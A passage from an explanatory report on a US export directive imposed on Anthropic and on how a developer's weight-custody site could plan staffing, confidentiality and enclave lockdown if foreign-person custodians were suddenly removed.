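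By the standards of Mitch and colleagues, the directive is almost the opposite of California's law. Its penalty took effect within hours, but there was no published requirement that Anthropic could have met beforehand. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the order and whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler told the House committee that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments. The government can therefore issue them quickly in an emergency, but is also more likely to make mistakes.

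### Preparing a site for a sudden order

A developer can't rule out another letter that covers weights or staff, so it should know in advance who could keep working. Suppose a site has 20 weight custodians, eight of whom are foreign persons under the export rules. If an order removed those eight immediately, the other 12 would have to cover every shift. Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes more than eight full-time staff, so a site with two such rooms would need more than 16 and would not have enough.

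The company's export lawyers can keep the list of who would be affected and not share it with the managers who hire and promote, so that those managers don't pass people over for being on it. The site can also train reserve custodians and prepare a procedure for locking the enclave safely if too few people remain. It should rehearse this as it would a power failure, because a thief could exploit an unplanned handover of keys and badges.
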